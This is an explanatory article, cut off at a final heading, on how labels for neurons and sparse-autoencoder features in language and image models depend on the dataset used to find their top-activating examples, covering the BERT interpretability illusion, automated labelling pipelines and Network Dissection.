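# Dataset dependence of neuron and feature interpretations

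## How a neuron or feature is given a meaning

A language model such as BERT splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector or just an activation. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. One of the most common methods is to pick one position in the vector, find the inputs for which the number there is largest, and give it a short label based on what those inputs have in common, such as "names of capital cities".

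The method depends on the dataset the researcher searches, so a different dataset may lead to a different label even though the network is unchanged.

### Neurons, directions and scores

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, count 768 of them in the output of each layer of BERT base. A direction is any vector in the same space. An input's score on a direction is the dot product of the direction and the input's activation vector, calculated by multiplying the two coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, treat a neuron as a special case, the direction with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else.

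Take a toy layer with three coordinates and two sentences, A with activation (0.5, 2.0, −1.0) and B with activation (1.5, 0.2, −2.0). On the second neuron A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.2. On the direction (0.6, 0, −0.8), A scores 0.3 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.1 and B scores 0.9 + 0 + 1.6 = 2.5. So A comes first for the neuron and B comes first for the direction. In real work the ranking covers many thousands of sentences, and the handful with the highest scores are the unit's top-activating examples. ("Unit" is a convenient word for anything that gives one number per input and to which someone assigns a meaning.)

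### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are awkward units to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of labelling methods, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents a vast number of concepts as combinations of neurons, so each neuron takes part in many of them.

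A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the combinations. It is a small second network that rebuilds the first network's activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. It works in two steps:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix E, adds a constant vector b, and applies the function σ, which sets most of the results to zero. This gives the sparse code f, with one number for each dictionary entry. The decoder multiplies each column of D, which is one of the dictionary's directions, by its number in f, then adds the results and another constant vector c to get the reconstruction x̂. Training reduces the squared error between x and x̂ while keeping the code sparse, either by penalizing active entries or by keeping only the k largest.

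A feature is one entry of the dictionary, together with its activation on each input. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the report on a large public set of SAEs from Google, uses the term "latent" instead, to distinguish what the SAE learned from the concepts that the model itself may use.

Suppose the toy layer also has a dictionary with four entries: the three neurons and the direction (0.6, 0, −0.8). Suppose too that the constants are zero and the encoder gives sentence A the code (0, 2.0, 0, 1.0). The reconstruction is then 2.0 × (0, 1, 0) + 1.0 × (0.6, 0, −0.8) = (0.6, 2.0, −0.8). The true activation was (0.5, 2.0, −1.0), so two of the four dictionary entries are enough to reconstruct it fairly closely.

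Two measures describe how well an SAE does this. L0 is the number of active features per token, averaged over a body of text; the toy example would contribute a 2. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers more than 200 SAEs, gives 20 to 200 as the usual range. Explained variance is 1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x), the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) reports an explained variance of about 0.86 for a standard SAE design with 65,536 dictionary entries and 64 active features per token, trained on one layer of Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. Both measures are averages over a particular body of text, so an SAE that scores 0.86 on web pages may score differently on other text.

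Jaccard overlap compares two sets, such as the features active in one corpus and those active in another. It is the number of items the sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. Two lists of 100 features with 50 in common have an overlap of 50/150, or one third, even though half of each list matches.

### From examples to a label

The basic procedure is older than SAEs. Sajjad and colleagues describe a 2017 version in which Kádár and colleagues took the 20 five-word snippets that activated each neuron most and worked out by hand what they had in common. Because an SAE can have millions of features, researchers now usually have a language model do this.

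Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a collection of web text, through the model and its SAE and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens, and had the language model Llama 3.1 70B write a short description of the pattern. They then scored the description with a test called detection, in which a language model received the description and a new set of passages and had to identify which ones activate the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the language model decides whether the marks are in the right place. Guessing gets about half the answers right in either test.

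OpenAI researchers introduced an earlier scoring method in 2023 for GPT-4's explanations of neurons. A model predicts how strongly the unit responds to each token, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version that takes less compute. The corpus is the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, cut into 64-token fragments. GPT-4 writes the label from five of the twenty strongest fragments, and GPT-3.5 makes predictions for five other strong fragments and five random ones. Because half of the ten scored fragments come from the top of the activation range, a label that fits only the strongest activations will score better than it should.

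Paulo and colleagues examined a feature whose label depended on which examples the labelling model was given. From the top examples, the model described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. From examples across the whole range of activation, it wrote a looser description that included buffers and cushions but also "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The looser label scored 0.93 on detection, against 0.74 for the narrow one. (The common thread may simply be the letters b-u-f-f, which neither label mentions.) For another feature, which responded to talk of food and leftovers, the top examples gave a clear label that scored 0.89, while the wider sample gave a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, barely above chance. On average, labels from the wider samples scored higher. The labels differed in these ways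 even though all the examples came from a single corpus.

More recent work tests labels more strictly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses one set of articles for writing labels and a separate set for testing them, each with about 500,000 tokens. The labelling model sees up to ten top examples and five more from each quarter of the activation range. Two language models write labels, and each tests the other's. To make the test harder, some of the passages where the feature is inactive are chosen because a similar feature is active in them. This method guards well against labels that fit only the passages used to write them. It protects much less when both sets of articles share the same subjects and style, since a label may depend on those.

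### What a corpus can leave out

Sajjad and colleagues note that a neuron may represent something that never occurs in the corpus, in which case sorting the corpus will not reveal it. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a feature whose example texts on Neuronpedia, a public website that displays SAE features, do not contain the token "endforeach", a PHP keyword. When the researchers placed candidate tokens in six short templates, "endforeach" ranked first in five and second in the sixth. The token may well occur somewhere in the underlying corpus, but anyone who labelled the feature from the displayed examples would have missed it.

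Some features never activate on a given dataset. Paulo and colleagues looked at an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on Gemma 2 9B. On their RedPajama sample, 15% of the features were never active, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. On the Pile, a large mixed collection of text that they consider closer to the SAE's own training data, the shares fell to 1% and 15%. Passage length explains part of the inactivity, because longer passages also activated many of the features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how the details of a labelling pipeline affect its scores, notes that the corpus therefore determines which features get a score at all.

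For the features that remained, the choice of corpus hardly affected the scores, with a median detection score of 0.74 for RedPajama and 0.76 for the Pile. Paulo and colleagues concluded that it does not matter much whether one labels features with the SAE's own training data. This is reassuring about the quality of labels in general, but a given feature could still receive different labels from the two corpora, since two quite different labels can each score 0.75 on their own text.

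### Four bodies of data

Several collections of text or images stand behind a single label, and "the dataset" can mean any of them.

| Body of data | What it is | What a study learns by varying it |
|---|---|---|
| Model training data | The text or images on which the developers trained the model | Whether differently trained models have different units |
| Dictionary training corpus | The text whose activations trained the SAE | Whether the same model yields a different dictionary |
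| Labelling corpus (the "probing dataset" in work on images) | The inputs that supplied the examples behind a label | Whether the same unit gets a different label |
| Test corpus | The inputs on which someone later checks or uses the label or dictionary | Whether an existing label or dictionary still holds |

Neurons need no dictionary, so the second row does not apply to them. Reading one neuron's top examples in several corpora varies only the labelling corpus. Testing a label written from English text on another language varies the test corpus. Training two SAEs on the same model with different text varies the dictionary corpus, so the features themselves may differ even before they are labelled.

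In practice, these choices often change together. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs for the base versions of Google's Gemma 3 models on text similar to the models' own training text. For the chat versions, they continued training those SAEs on conversations, with prompts from public collections and replies from the Gemma models. If a feature differs between the two SAEs, the change of model or the change of text could be the cause, and comparing the two SAEs alone can't show which. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs on the Pile and also took the examples for their labels from it, but measured L0 on OpenWebText. This is fine as long as readers don't take the L0 figure to describe the Pile.

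Even careful authors can confuse a model's training data with the text used to interpret it. Feldhus and Kopf write that a model probably cannot represent a concept missing from its training data and that descriptions are therefore limited by "the underlying dataset", and they cite Bolukbasi and colleagues for the resulting illusion. But Bolukbasi and colleagues used a single BERT model with fixed training data and changed only the sentences they fed it. Feldhus and Kopf's survey is more useful for its list of the source datasets used in practice, which includes WebText, OpenWebText, RedPajama-v2, the Pile, C4, a mixture of chat logs and web text, and, for one study, "unspecified". Labels from different papers are thus based on different text, and this often goes unmentioned.

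### When the label changes

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top examples for neuron 221 in BERT were questions about the meaning of songs in one corpus and sentences about dated events in another. It is unclear what to conclude about a neuron when its top examples differ this way between corpora.

A neuron may have several meanings. If one corpus happens to contain strong examples of only one meaning, such as songs, and a second corpus has strong examples of only another, such as dates, the neuron will get two different labels, each correct but incomplete. Songs and dates would both activate the neuron, whichever corpus the sentences came from.

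Alternatively, the unit may have one meaning that is broader than either label, with each corpus showing only part of it. The buffer feature seems to be a small-scale example. If the unit does have a broader meaning, some single description should predict its activation in both corpora better than the two narrow labels joined by "or".

At worst, the label may describe the corpus rather than the neuron or feature. Sentences that are close together in a model's activation space tend to be similar, so the highest-scoring sentences on almost any direction can share a topic, which a reader will naturally use as the label. A sign of this would be that new sentences that fit the label perfectly activate the unit no more than usual.

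These possibilities can overlap. A polysemantic neuron, for example, may have one real meaning and another that comes from the corpus. To tell the possibilities apart, a researcher needs text from more than one source, some of it chosen because it fits the label rather than because it activates the neuron strongly. A label can score well on held-out passages from the original corpus in all three cases.

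## A BERT neuron with three apparent meanings

The questions about songs that most activated neuron 221 came from Quora, and the sentences about dated events came from Wikipedia. When Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked sentences from novels by how strongly they activated the same neuron, they found a third pattern, incompatible with the other two. Each list looks convincing by itself, so a researcher who had seen only one would have had little reason to look for another.

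Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion" because the neuron seems to encode one simple concept when it in fact encodes something far more complex. Later discussions of the problem often start from their April 2021 paper. The researchers also looked beyond this one neuron, running a comparison with random directions and trying to work out where the patterns come from.

### How the study worked

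The model was BERT-base, the smaller of the two models that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). It has 12 layers and puts a special classification token in front of every input. This token's final-layer vector serves as a summary of the whole input when the model is adapted to a classification task. Bolukbasi and colleagues used this vector as the sentence embedding, so each neuron in their study has one activation per sentence rather than one per token.

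They collected 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia, novels, and QNLI, a benchmark that pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. Devlin and colleagues had trained BERT on English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a large collection of books (800 million words), so three of the four datasets come from sources it was trained on. Unfamiliar text therefore can't explain why neuron 221 seems to have different meanings in Wikipedia and in novels, though it might explain an odd result on Quora.

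For a given neuron and dataset, the researchers took the ten sentences that activated the neuron most and asked two annotators, from a group of six, whether the sentences had something in common. They did the same for random directions in the 768-dimensional space. As a control, they showed the annotators randomly chosen sentences.

| How the sentences were chosen | Sets | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|---|
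| Highest activation on a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest score on a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across all four datasets. At a rate of 80%, a neuron should show a pattern in about 3.2 of the four, so most datasets with a pattern had their own, and neuron 221 was fairly typical.

### Neurons against random directions

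The comparison with random directions is probably the most damaging result in the paper. Annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, although nobody would expect a random direction to stand for a concept. If the top sentences for almost any direction share a pattern, then finding a pattern for a neuron is very weak evidence that the neuron encodes anything.

The samples are small, though, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the paper reports no confidence intervals. The percentages correspond to 20 of 25 sets for neurons, 27 of 33 for random directions and 4 of 29 for random sentences. Standard 95% intervals are about 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. Neurons could therefore be moderately better or worse than random directions without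 the study detecting it, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between top-scoring sentences and random ones.

Researchers had already argued about this for image networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most activated single units with those that most activated random directions, both in a digit classifier and in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Both sets of images looked coherent. One random direction in the digit network, for example, picked out digits with a round stroke at the top. They concluded that neurons were no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents, but they based this on looking at examples and did not quantify it.

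Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did count, and got the opposite result. They took 256 units from a late layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes and ran the network on a large set of images in which people had marked objects, parts, textures and other concepts. For each unit, they kept the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap between these regions and the regions marked for that concept was more than 4% of their combined area. They then rotated the layer's axes at random, which keeps all the information but replaces every neuron with a mixture of neurons. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

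I would not read this as a flat contradiction, and neither study of image networks involved text.

Bau and colleagues required a direction to match a concept from a fixed list across a whole labelled image collection. The BERT annotators could name any pattern they noticed in ten sentences, which is a looser test, so a direction can easily pass it and still fail the one Bau and colleagues used.

The type of neuron may matter too. The BERT study used coordinates of a layer's output, and the researcher Neel Nanda expects that the features there mostly don't line up with single coordinates (*An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, an undated reading list). Neurons inside MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, seem to be better units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they form as sparse a basis as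 SAE features in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

SAEs have since been compared with a random control too. Shi and colleagues review 2026 experiments in which Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs while freezing part of each SAE at its random starting values, or keeping the dictionary's directions close to their starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. The control is weaker than the one for BERT, because the other parts of each SAE still learned from real activations. SAEs with frozen random directions did markedly worse than normal ones in a test that edited features while the model worked out which person a sentence referred to. This shows that learned directions can be useful, but readable labels are poor evidence that they are.

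### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the layout of BERT's embedding space. Different datasets occupy different regions, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. Annotators who are a little too ready to see patterns add to the effect.

To check that the datasets occupy separate regions, they trained a linear classifier, which divides the space with flat boundaries, and found that it could identify which dataset a sentence came from. They also compared the activation ranges of each dataset's top ten sentences and found that the ranges overlapped by only 38%. So a sentence in one dataset's top ten may have an activation that would be ordinary in another dataset, or far above any found there.

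An earlier paper, *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (Aharoni and Goldberg, 2020), supports this. Aharoni and Goldberg took 2,000 sentences from each of five sources: film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran and software manuals. They averaged BERT-base's final-layer token vectors for each sentence, then used an algorithm to group the averages into five clusters without using the source labels. When they labelled each cluster by its most common source, 87.66% of the sentences were in the cluster that matched their source, compared with 24.31% for a standard topic model. Many of the misplaced sentences resembled the cluster they were placed in, such as a subtitle about the International Criminal Court that was grouped with the legal texts. The regions seem to reflect subject and style, which usually differ between datasets,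 rather than the source itself.

*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports that neural networks could tell which of several collections of filtered web text a passage came from, even though the collections had similar origins. The networks did this with surprisingly high accuracy, using small differences in formatting, vocabulary and content, while people did poorly. These networks were trained specifically to classify passages by source, so the result doesn't show that a single neuron would get different labels from two such collections. But it does suggest that we shouldn't assume the labels would match just because both collections are web text.

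Bolukbasi and colleagues used a locality score, which is higher when the sentences in a set lie closer together in the embedding space. Top-activating sentences scored 0.026 and random ones 0.010. The difference is in the expected direction, but closeness is hard to measure in models like BERT. According to *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), a few "rogue" coordinates can dominate cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are, and hide the structure of the rest of the space. Recomputing the locality scores without those coordinates would show whether the gap remains.

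The annotators seem to have imagined few of the patterns. They found patterns in 14% of the random sets, where any pattern was presumably a coincidence. If they also found patterns in 14% of the neuron sets that had no real one, the share of neuron sets with a real pattern would be (0.80 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14), or about 77%. Most of the patterns are really in the sentences, but it is a mistake to attribute them to the neuron.

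### An example in two dimensions

Even a made-up space with two neurons can produce the illusion. Suppose we have two corpora, one of questions and one of encyclopedia sentences, with three topics each. All the sentences on a topic lie very close to the position listed for that topic in the table. The last three columns give each topic's scores on the two neurons and on an arbitrary diagonal direction, (0.6, −0.8).

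| Corpus | Topic | Position | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Songs | (2.0, 6.0) | 2.0 | 6.0 | −3.6 |
| Questions | Health | (1.0, 7.0) | 1.0 | 7.0 | −5.0 |
| Questions | Programming | (0.5, 5.5) | 0.5 | 5.5 | −4.1 |
| Encyclopedia | Battles | (4.0, 1.0) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Encyclopedia | Plants | (3.0, 2.0) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Encyclopedia | Rivers | (3.5, 0.0) | 3.5 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

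The top questions for neuron 1 are all about songs, and its top encyclopedia sentences are all about battles. For neuron 2, the questions are about health and the sentences are about plants. For the diagonal direction, the questions are about songs and the sentences are about rivers, and these lists are as coherent as the neurons' lists. The only connection between songs and battles is that each topic happens to lie at the right-hand edge of its own corpus.

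Neuron 1's score depends mostly on which corpus a sentence resembles, so the label "songs or battles" doesn't fit either. Sentences about plants score 3.0, well above any question about a song. Now suppose that an encyclopedia sentence about a song lies at (3.1, 1.5), near the other encyclopedia sentences. It would score higher than every song question but lower than the sentences about rivers and battles, so nobody would pick it out as a strong example of anything.

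Merging the corpora doesn't solve the problem either. Every encyclopedia sentence scores higher than every question on neuron 1, so the top of the combined list contains only sentences about battles. A researcher would arrive at one label and wouldn't know that the questions alone would have led to another.

The same reasoning applies to BERT's space, which has 768 dimensions and far more topics. The sentences that score highest on a direction lie at one outer edge of the cloud. If neighboring sentences are alike, the sentences at that edge will usually share a theme.

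### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model's space can contain a concept. A global concept follows a direction throughout the space. If moving along some direction makes sentences more negative in tone in questions, novels and encyclopedia articles alike, then negative tone is a global concept and the direction's label is accurate. A dataset-level concept follows a direction only within the region of one dataset. For example, a direction might track tone among questions but be unrelated to it among encyclopedia sentences.

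The sentences of a local concept form a cluster, so the model does in some sense group them together, but the concept has no direction, because moving further along any line leads out of the cluster into something else. The songs in the example above are a local concept. Questions about songs come first among the questions on neuron 1, but the questions below them, on health and programming, are not weaker examples of songs.

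Top-activating examples can make a local concept look global, and they can also miss a local concept entirely. Suppose the corpus also contains questions about cooking, which form a compact cluster at (1.2, 6.1). This point lies inside the triangle formed by songs, health and programming, so its score on any direction is a weighted average of their three scores and can never be higher than all of them. No neuron or direction will therefore put cooking at the top of the list.

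These categories describe where concepts lie in the space, but not whether the model uses them. Shi and colleagues point out that checking a label on other corpora can rule out labels that hold in only one corpus, but whether the model relies on the direction is a separate causal question.

### Looking for directions that hold everywhere

Bolukbasi and colleagues couldn't distinguish a local concept from a global one using only the ten top sentences, so they also looked at the rest of the activation range. They paired neurons with tokens and checked whether the token's frequency changed monotonically, either rising or falling throughout, as the neuron's activation increased. A neuron with a global concept should show such a trend in every dataset, at least for tokens closely tied to the concept.

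Depending on the dataset, 23% to 30% of the neuron–token pairs had a monotonic trend, but only 1.9% had one in all four datasets. So only about 6% to 8% of the trends found in one dataset appeared in all four.

The paper's chance rate of 1.7% applies to a single dataset, so its closeness to 1.9% does not suggest that the surviving trends are noise. Splitting the sentences into five bands by activation and putting the five frequencies in random order gives 120 possible orders. One rises throughout and one falls throughout, and 2/120 is 1.7%. The probability of a steady rise or fall in each of four independent datasets is about one in 13 million.

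But that comparison is too generous, because trends within a dataset are clearly much more common than 1.7%. A fairer comparison uses the observed rates to calculate how often four trends would coincide if the datasets were unrelated. Multiplying four rates between 23% and 30% gives between 0.3% and 0.8%. The observed 1.9% is still two to seven times higher, so some neurons do seem to be related to certain tokens across quite different kinds of text.

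How much this says about concepts is less clear. Common tokens have steadier frequencies than rare ones, so they are more likely to show a clean trend in every dataset, and this alone would push the figure above what independence predicts. Some trends may also reflect the form of a sentence, such as its length or whether it is a question. On the other hand, the test will miss real global concepts whose typical words hardly occur in one of the four datasets, because a handful of occurrences can't produce a reliable trend. The result is best taken as tentative evidence that global directions exist and that most of the apparent ones found in a single dataset are something else. (The so-called knowledge neurons, which researchers identified from prompts about particular facts, may be among the exceptions.)

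### An explanation from superposition

Nanda interprets the BERT result in terms of superposition, an idea that *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularized a year after the BERT study. A neuron's top examples show whichever feature in the corpus aligns most closely with it. Quora and Wikipedia contain different features in different proportions, so the best-aligned feature differs between them. He adds that it benefits a model to make features share space if they rarely occur together, because they will then seldom interfere. Questions about the meaning of songs and statements about dated events would be good examples of such features.

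Under this explanation the labels are partly correct, since "songs" and "dated events" would both be real features that raise the activation of neuron 221. In the two-dimensional example, neither label was correct in any sense. The random-direction result doesn't decide between the two explanations, because a random direction will also be partly aligned with some features, which would make its top examples coherent too.

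One could test whether neuron 221 reflects a song feature by writing encyclopedia-style sentences about the meaning of songs and checking whether they score higher than closely matched sentences on other subjects. The tests in the 2021 paper are too coarse to show whether it does, and the answer might well vary from neuron to neuron.

### How far the result reaches

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied one model, BERT, and looked at its earlier layers only informally. BERT may be unusually prone to the problem. When Aharoni and Goldberg repeated their clustering with GPT-2, which reads text only from left to right, 70.30% of the sentences ended up in the right cluster, compared with 87.66% for BERT-base. When they didn't reduce the number of dimensions first, GPT-2 fell to 37.82% and BERT-base to 85.74%. If the regions are less distinct in GPT-style models, the labels may depend less on the corpus,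 but this is only a guess based on a different kind of test.

The choice of embedding is a more specific weakness. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the classification token's vector does not meaningfully represent a sentence without fine-tuning. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tested this on seven benchmarks by comparing the similarity between sentence vectors with human ratings of how similar the sentences are in meaning. The classification vector had an average rank correlation of 0.29. Averaging all of BERT's output vectors gave 0.55, and averaging vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, gave 0.61.

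It is a little surprising that annotators found so many patterns in a space that tracks meaning this poorly. The space may be good at grouping sentences by broad subject and form, which is enough to produce a coherent list of ten, but bad at the finer distinctions in the benchmarks. Most later work on language models examines activations token by token, where a top example is a particular word in context, so the percentages from the BERT study shouldn't be applied there without a new test.

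Ten sentences are also a tiny sample of a neuron's behavior, fewer than one in 10,000, since the four datasets average about 156,000 sentences each. A few outliers can determine the label, and they may be in the top ten for uninteresting reasons. In the clustering experiment, the sentences that BERT-base placed with the wrong source averaged 11.62 tokens, against 20.5 for the whole corpus. Of the 597 it wrongly grouped with the software manuals, 340 contained numbers. Short or oddly formatted sentences could similarly reach the top of a neuron's list.

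The annotators also knew which dataset they were reading, which could have raised the count of distinct patterns. Someone who knows that a list comes from Quora may describe it in terms that suit Quora, so a pattern common to two datasets might be counted as two. This is less of a problem for the comparison between neurons and random directions, because the same knowledge would affect both.

Some later researchers have tried to guard against the illusion by using a more varied corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next token, which the paper argues are more likely to behave consistently than the neurons in the BERT study. The top prompts for these neurons came from the Pile, and each set included text from at least two of the Pile's component datasets. This is a reasonable check, because a pattern that appears in several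 sources is less likely to be specific to one. But two sources are not many, and a combined ranking still favors whichever sources produce the highest activations. The paper acknowledges that this could happen with a neuron that peaks only in ordinary prose. Taking the top prompts from each component separately would have been a stronger test.

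## Image classifiers explained with different sets of images

The label of a neuron in an image classifier also depends on the dataset, and the effect is easier to measure with images than with text. With text, someone has to read ten sentences and name what they share. Several image datasets include hand-drawn outlines of the objects, so a program can choose and score the label.

### How Network Dissection chooses a label

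Bau and colleagues merged several of these collections into one, called Broden, for the method behind their AlexNet rotation experiment. Broden covers 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to objects and whole scenes. Network Dissection scores each concept by how well M, the regions where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5%, overlaps with L, the regions that people marked for the concept:

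IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

IoU (intersection over union) is the same Jaccard overlap as before, but computed from areas summed over the whole dataset instead of from counts. The neuron's label is the concept with the highest IoU, as long as this is above 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes that cutoff as surprisingly low and notes that even the best examples in the original paper reach only about 0.30.

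Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset limits the method, since a neuron that responds to something missing from Broden will score badly. Concepts that are rare in the dataset also get low scores. The neuron's regions always cover about 0.5% of the total area, so if pool tables cover 0.01% of it, the IoU for "pool table" can't exceed 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, even for a neuron that responds perfectly to every pool table. A concept that can't become a neuron's label in one dataset may therefore easily become its label in another.

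### One scene classifier, two sets of images

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much the choice of probing dataset affects explanations. They used a ResNet18, a small standard image network, trained on Places365 to sort photos into 365 types of scene. They explained the same network once with 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with 10,103 images from Pascal, both parts of Broden.

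The simplest of the three explanation methods tested is a regression that predicts the classifier's output from the objects in the image, with a penalty that keeps the list of objects short. With ADE20K, the objects that best predicted "hockey arena" were a grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were a plaything and a road. For "corn field", the Pascal list included a dog and a tire.

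The second method was Network Dissection. In the network's penultimate layer, 123 neurons received a label above the cutoff from both datasets, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found that 60 of them had very different labels. An appendix to the preprint, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), lists all 123 and puts the number at 69. The share is thus 49% or 56%, depending on what counts as very different. (The appendix includes some mild cases, such as "car" against "bus" and "sea" against "boat".)

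| Neuron | ADE20K label (IoU) | Pascal label (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 454 | car (0.218) | car (0.156) |
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |

The third method, TCAV, finds a direction for a chosen concept. A linear classifier is trained to separate the activations of images that contain, say, a sofa from those of images that don't, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary represents "sofa". Ramaswamy and colleagues did this separately on each dataset for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both. They scored each direction by AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. The directions scored well, averaging 0.92 for ADE20K and 0.88 for Pascal. But the cosine similarity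 between the two directions for the same concept averaged only about 0.09, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, and the two sofa directions were almost exactly perpendicular.

### Why the explanations differ

The explanations differ partly because the images do. ADE20K's bedroom images mostly show a whole room, while Pascal's tend to show a person or an animal on a bed. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images, which probably explains the dog in the corn field.

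Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether polysemantic neurons could explain the different labels. For each of the 69 neurons, they looked up its IoU for the other dataset's label. They concluded that polysemantic neurons were not the cause, because only 7 responded to both concepts above the cutoff.

This check is weaker than it looks because the two datasets seem to use different names for some objects. ADE20K's labels include "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train", where Pascal has "bus", "airplane" and "train". With Pascal, 18 of the 69 neurons received one of those three Pascal labels, and the ADE20K score for that label is exactly zero in all 18 cases. These zeros would be expected if ADE20K had no regions under the Pascal names, and the neurons could then not have passed the test however strongly they responded to buses, airplanes or trains. The labels still disagree, though, since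 "autobus" was available in ADE20K for neuron 257 and the method picked "tent".

The label "pool table" looks especially suspicious. Seven neurons got this label with ADE20K, but with Pascal, they got seven different labels: airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and TV. None of the seven neurons scored above 0.006 for pool tables in Pascal, though Pascal may have too few pool tables for a fair test.

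The TCAV result is harder to interpret. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, quite different directions can separate the same two groups of images, so a low cosine doesn't mean that the directions would sort new images differently. Testing each dataset's sofa direction on the other dataset's sofas would be more informative. Comparing directions from two halves of ADE20K would also show how much they vary within one dataset.

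Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the model's training data. As a rough measure of resemblance, they retrained the classifier's last layer on each probing dataset to imitate the original predictions. The retrained classifier matched those predictions for 75.7% of ADE20K images and 63.7% of Pascal images, so ADE20K is the better choice of the two, though not a close match to the training data. They also recommend using only concepts that are easier for a model to learn than the classes they explain, and fewer than 32 concepts per explanation.

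The first recommendation makes sense for someone who wants to know what the network learned. It is less helpful for someone who plans to run the classifier on photos like Pascal's, because the label "tent" doesn't indicate how neuron 257 will respond to them. Ramaswamy and colleagues also conclude that an explanation can only be used for images from the same distribution as the probing dataset. That seems slightly too strong, because about half of the 123 neurons kept the same or a similar label. However, they tested each method on only one model, so the proportion could be quite different for other models.

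### Labels without hand-drawn outlines

Ramaswamy and colleagues admit that the advice was hard to follow in 2023 because few datasets had the necessary annotations. Newer methods mostly don't need them. CLIP-Dissect, which *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies to vision transformers, accepts any set of images and any list of words. It uses CLIP, a network that places images and text in a shared space, to measure how well each word fits each image, then labels the neuron with the word that best matches its most activating images. *LINE* (2026) labels neurons using a language model and an image generator, but the paper predicts problems in specialized areas such as medical imaging, where good generators may not exist.

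In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) used ADE20K, a badly mismatched probing dataset, to label neurons in a ResNet50 trained to identify bird species. The best-matching concepts for the strongest activations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", neither of which is useful for identifying birds. "Pool table" also appeared seven times in the scene classifier, which suggests that something about ADE20K makes this label more likely. The high IoU is worrying too, because it is far above the usual cutoff and would normally count as strong support.

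La Rosa and Gilpin then switched to bird images and replaced human annotators with a segmentation model that can outline any concept the user names. One hundred people rated the relevance of the resulting explanations 4.30 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.51 for the explanations from ADE20K.

They also compared human and automatic outlines on the same ADE20K images, this time for a scene classifier. For the strongest activations, the two sets of explanations shared only 56% of their concepts. Some of the differences were trivial, such as "CD player" versus "video player". Still, annotating the same images differently can change an explanation, which probably explains some of the disagreement between ADE20K and Pascal.

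### How many images are enough

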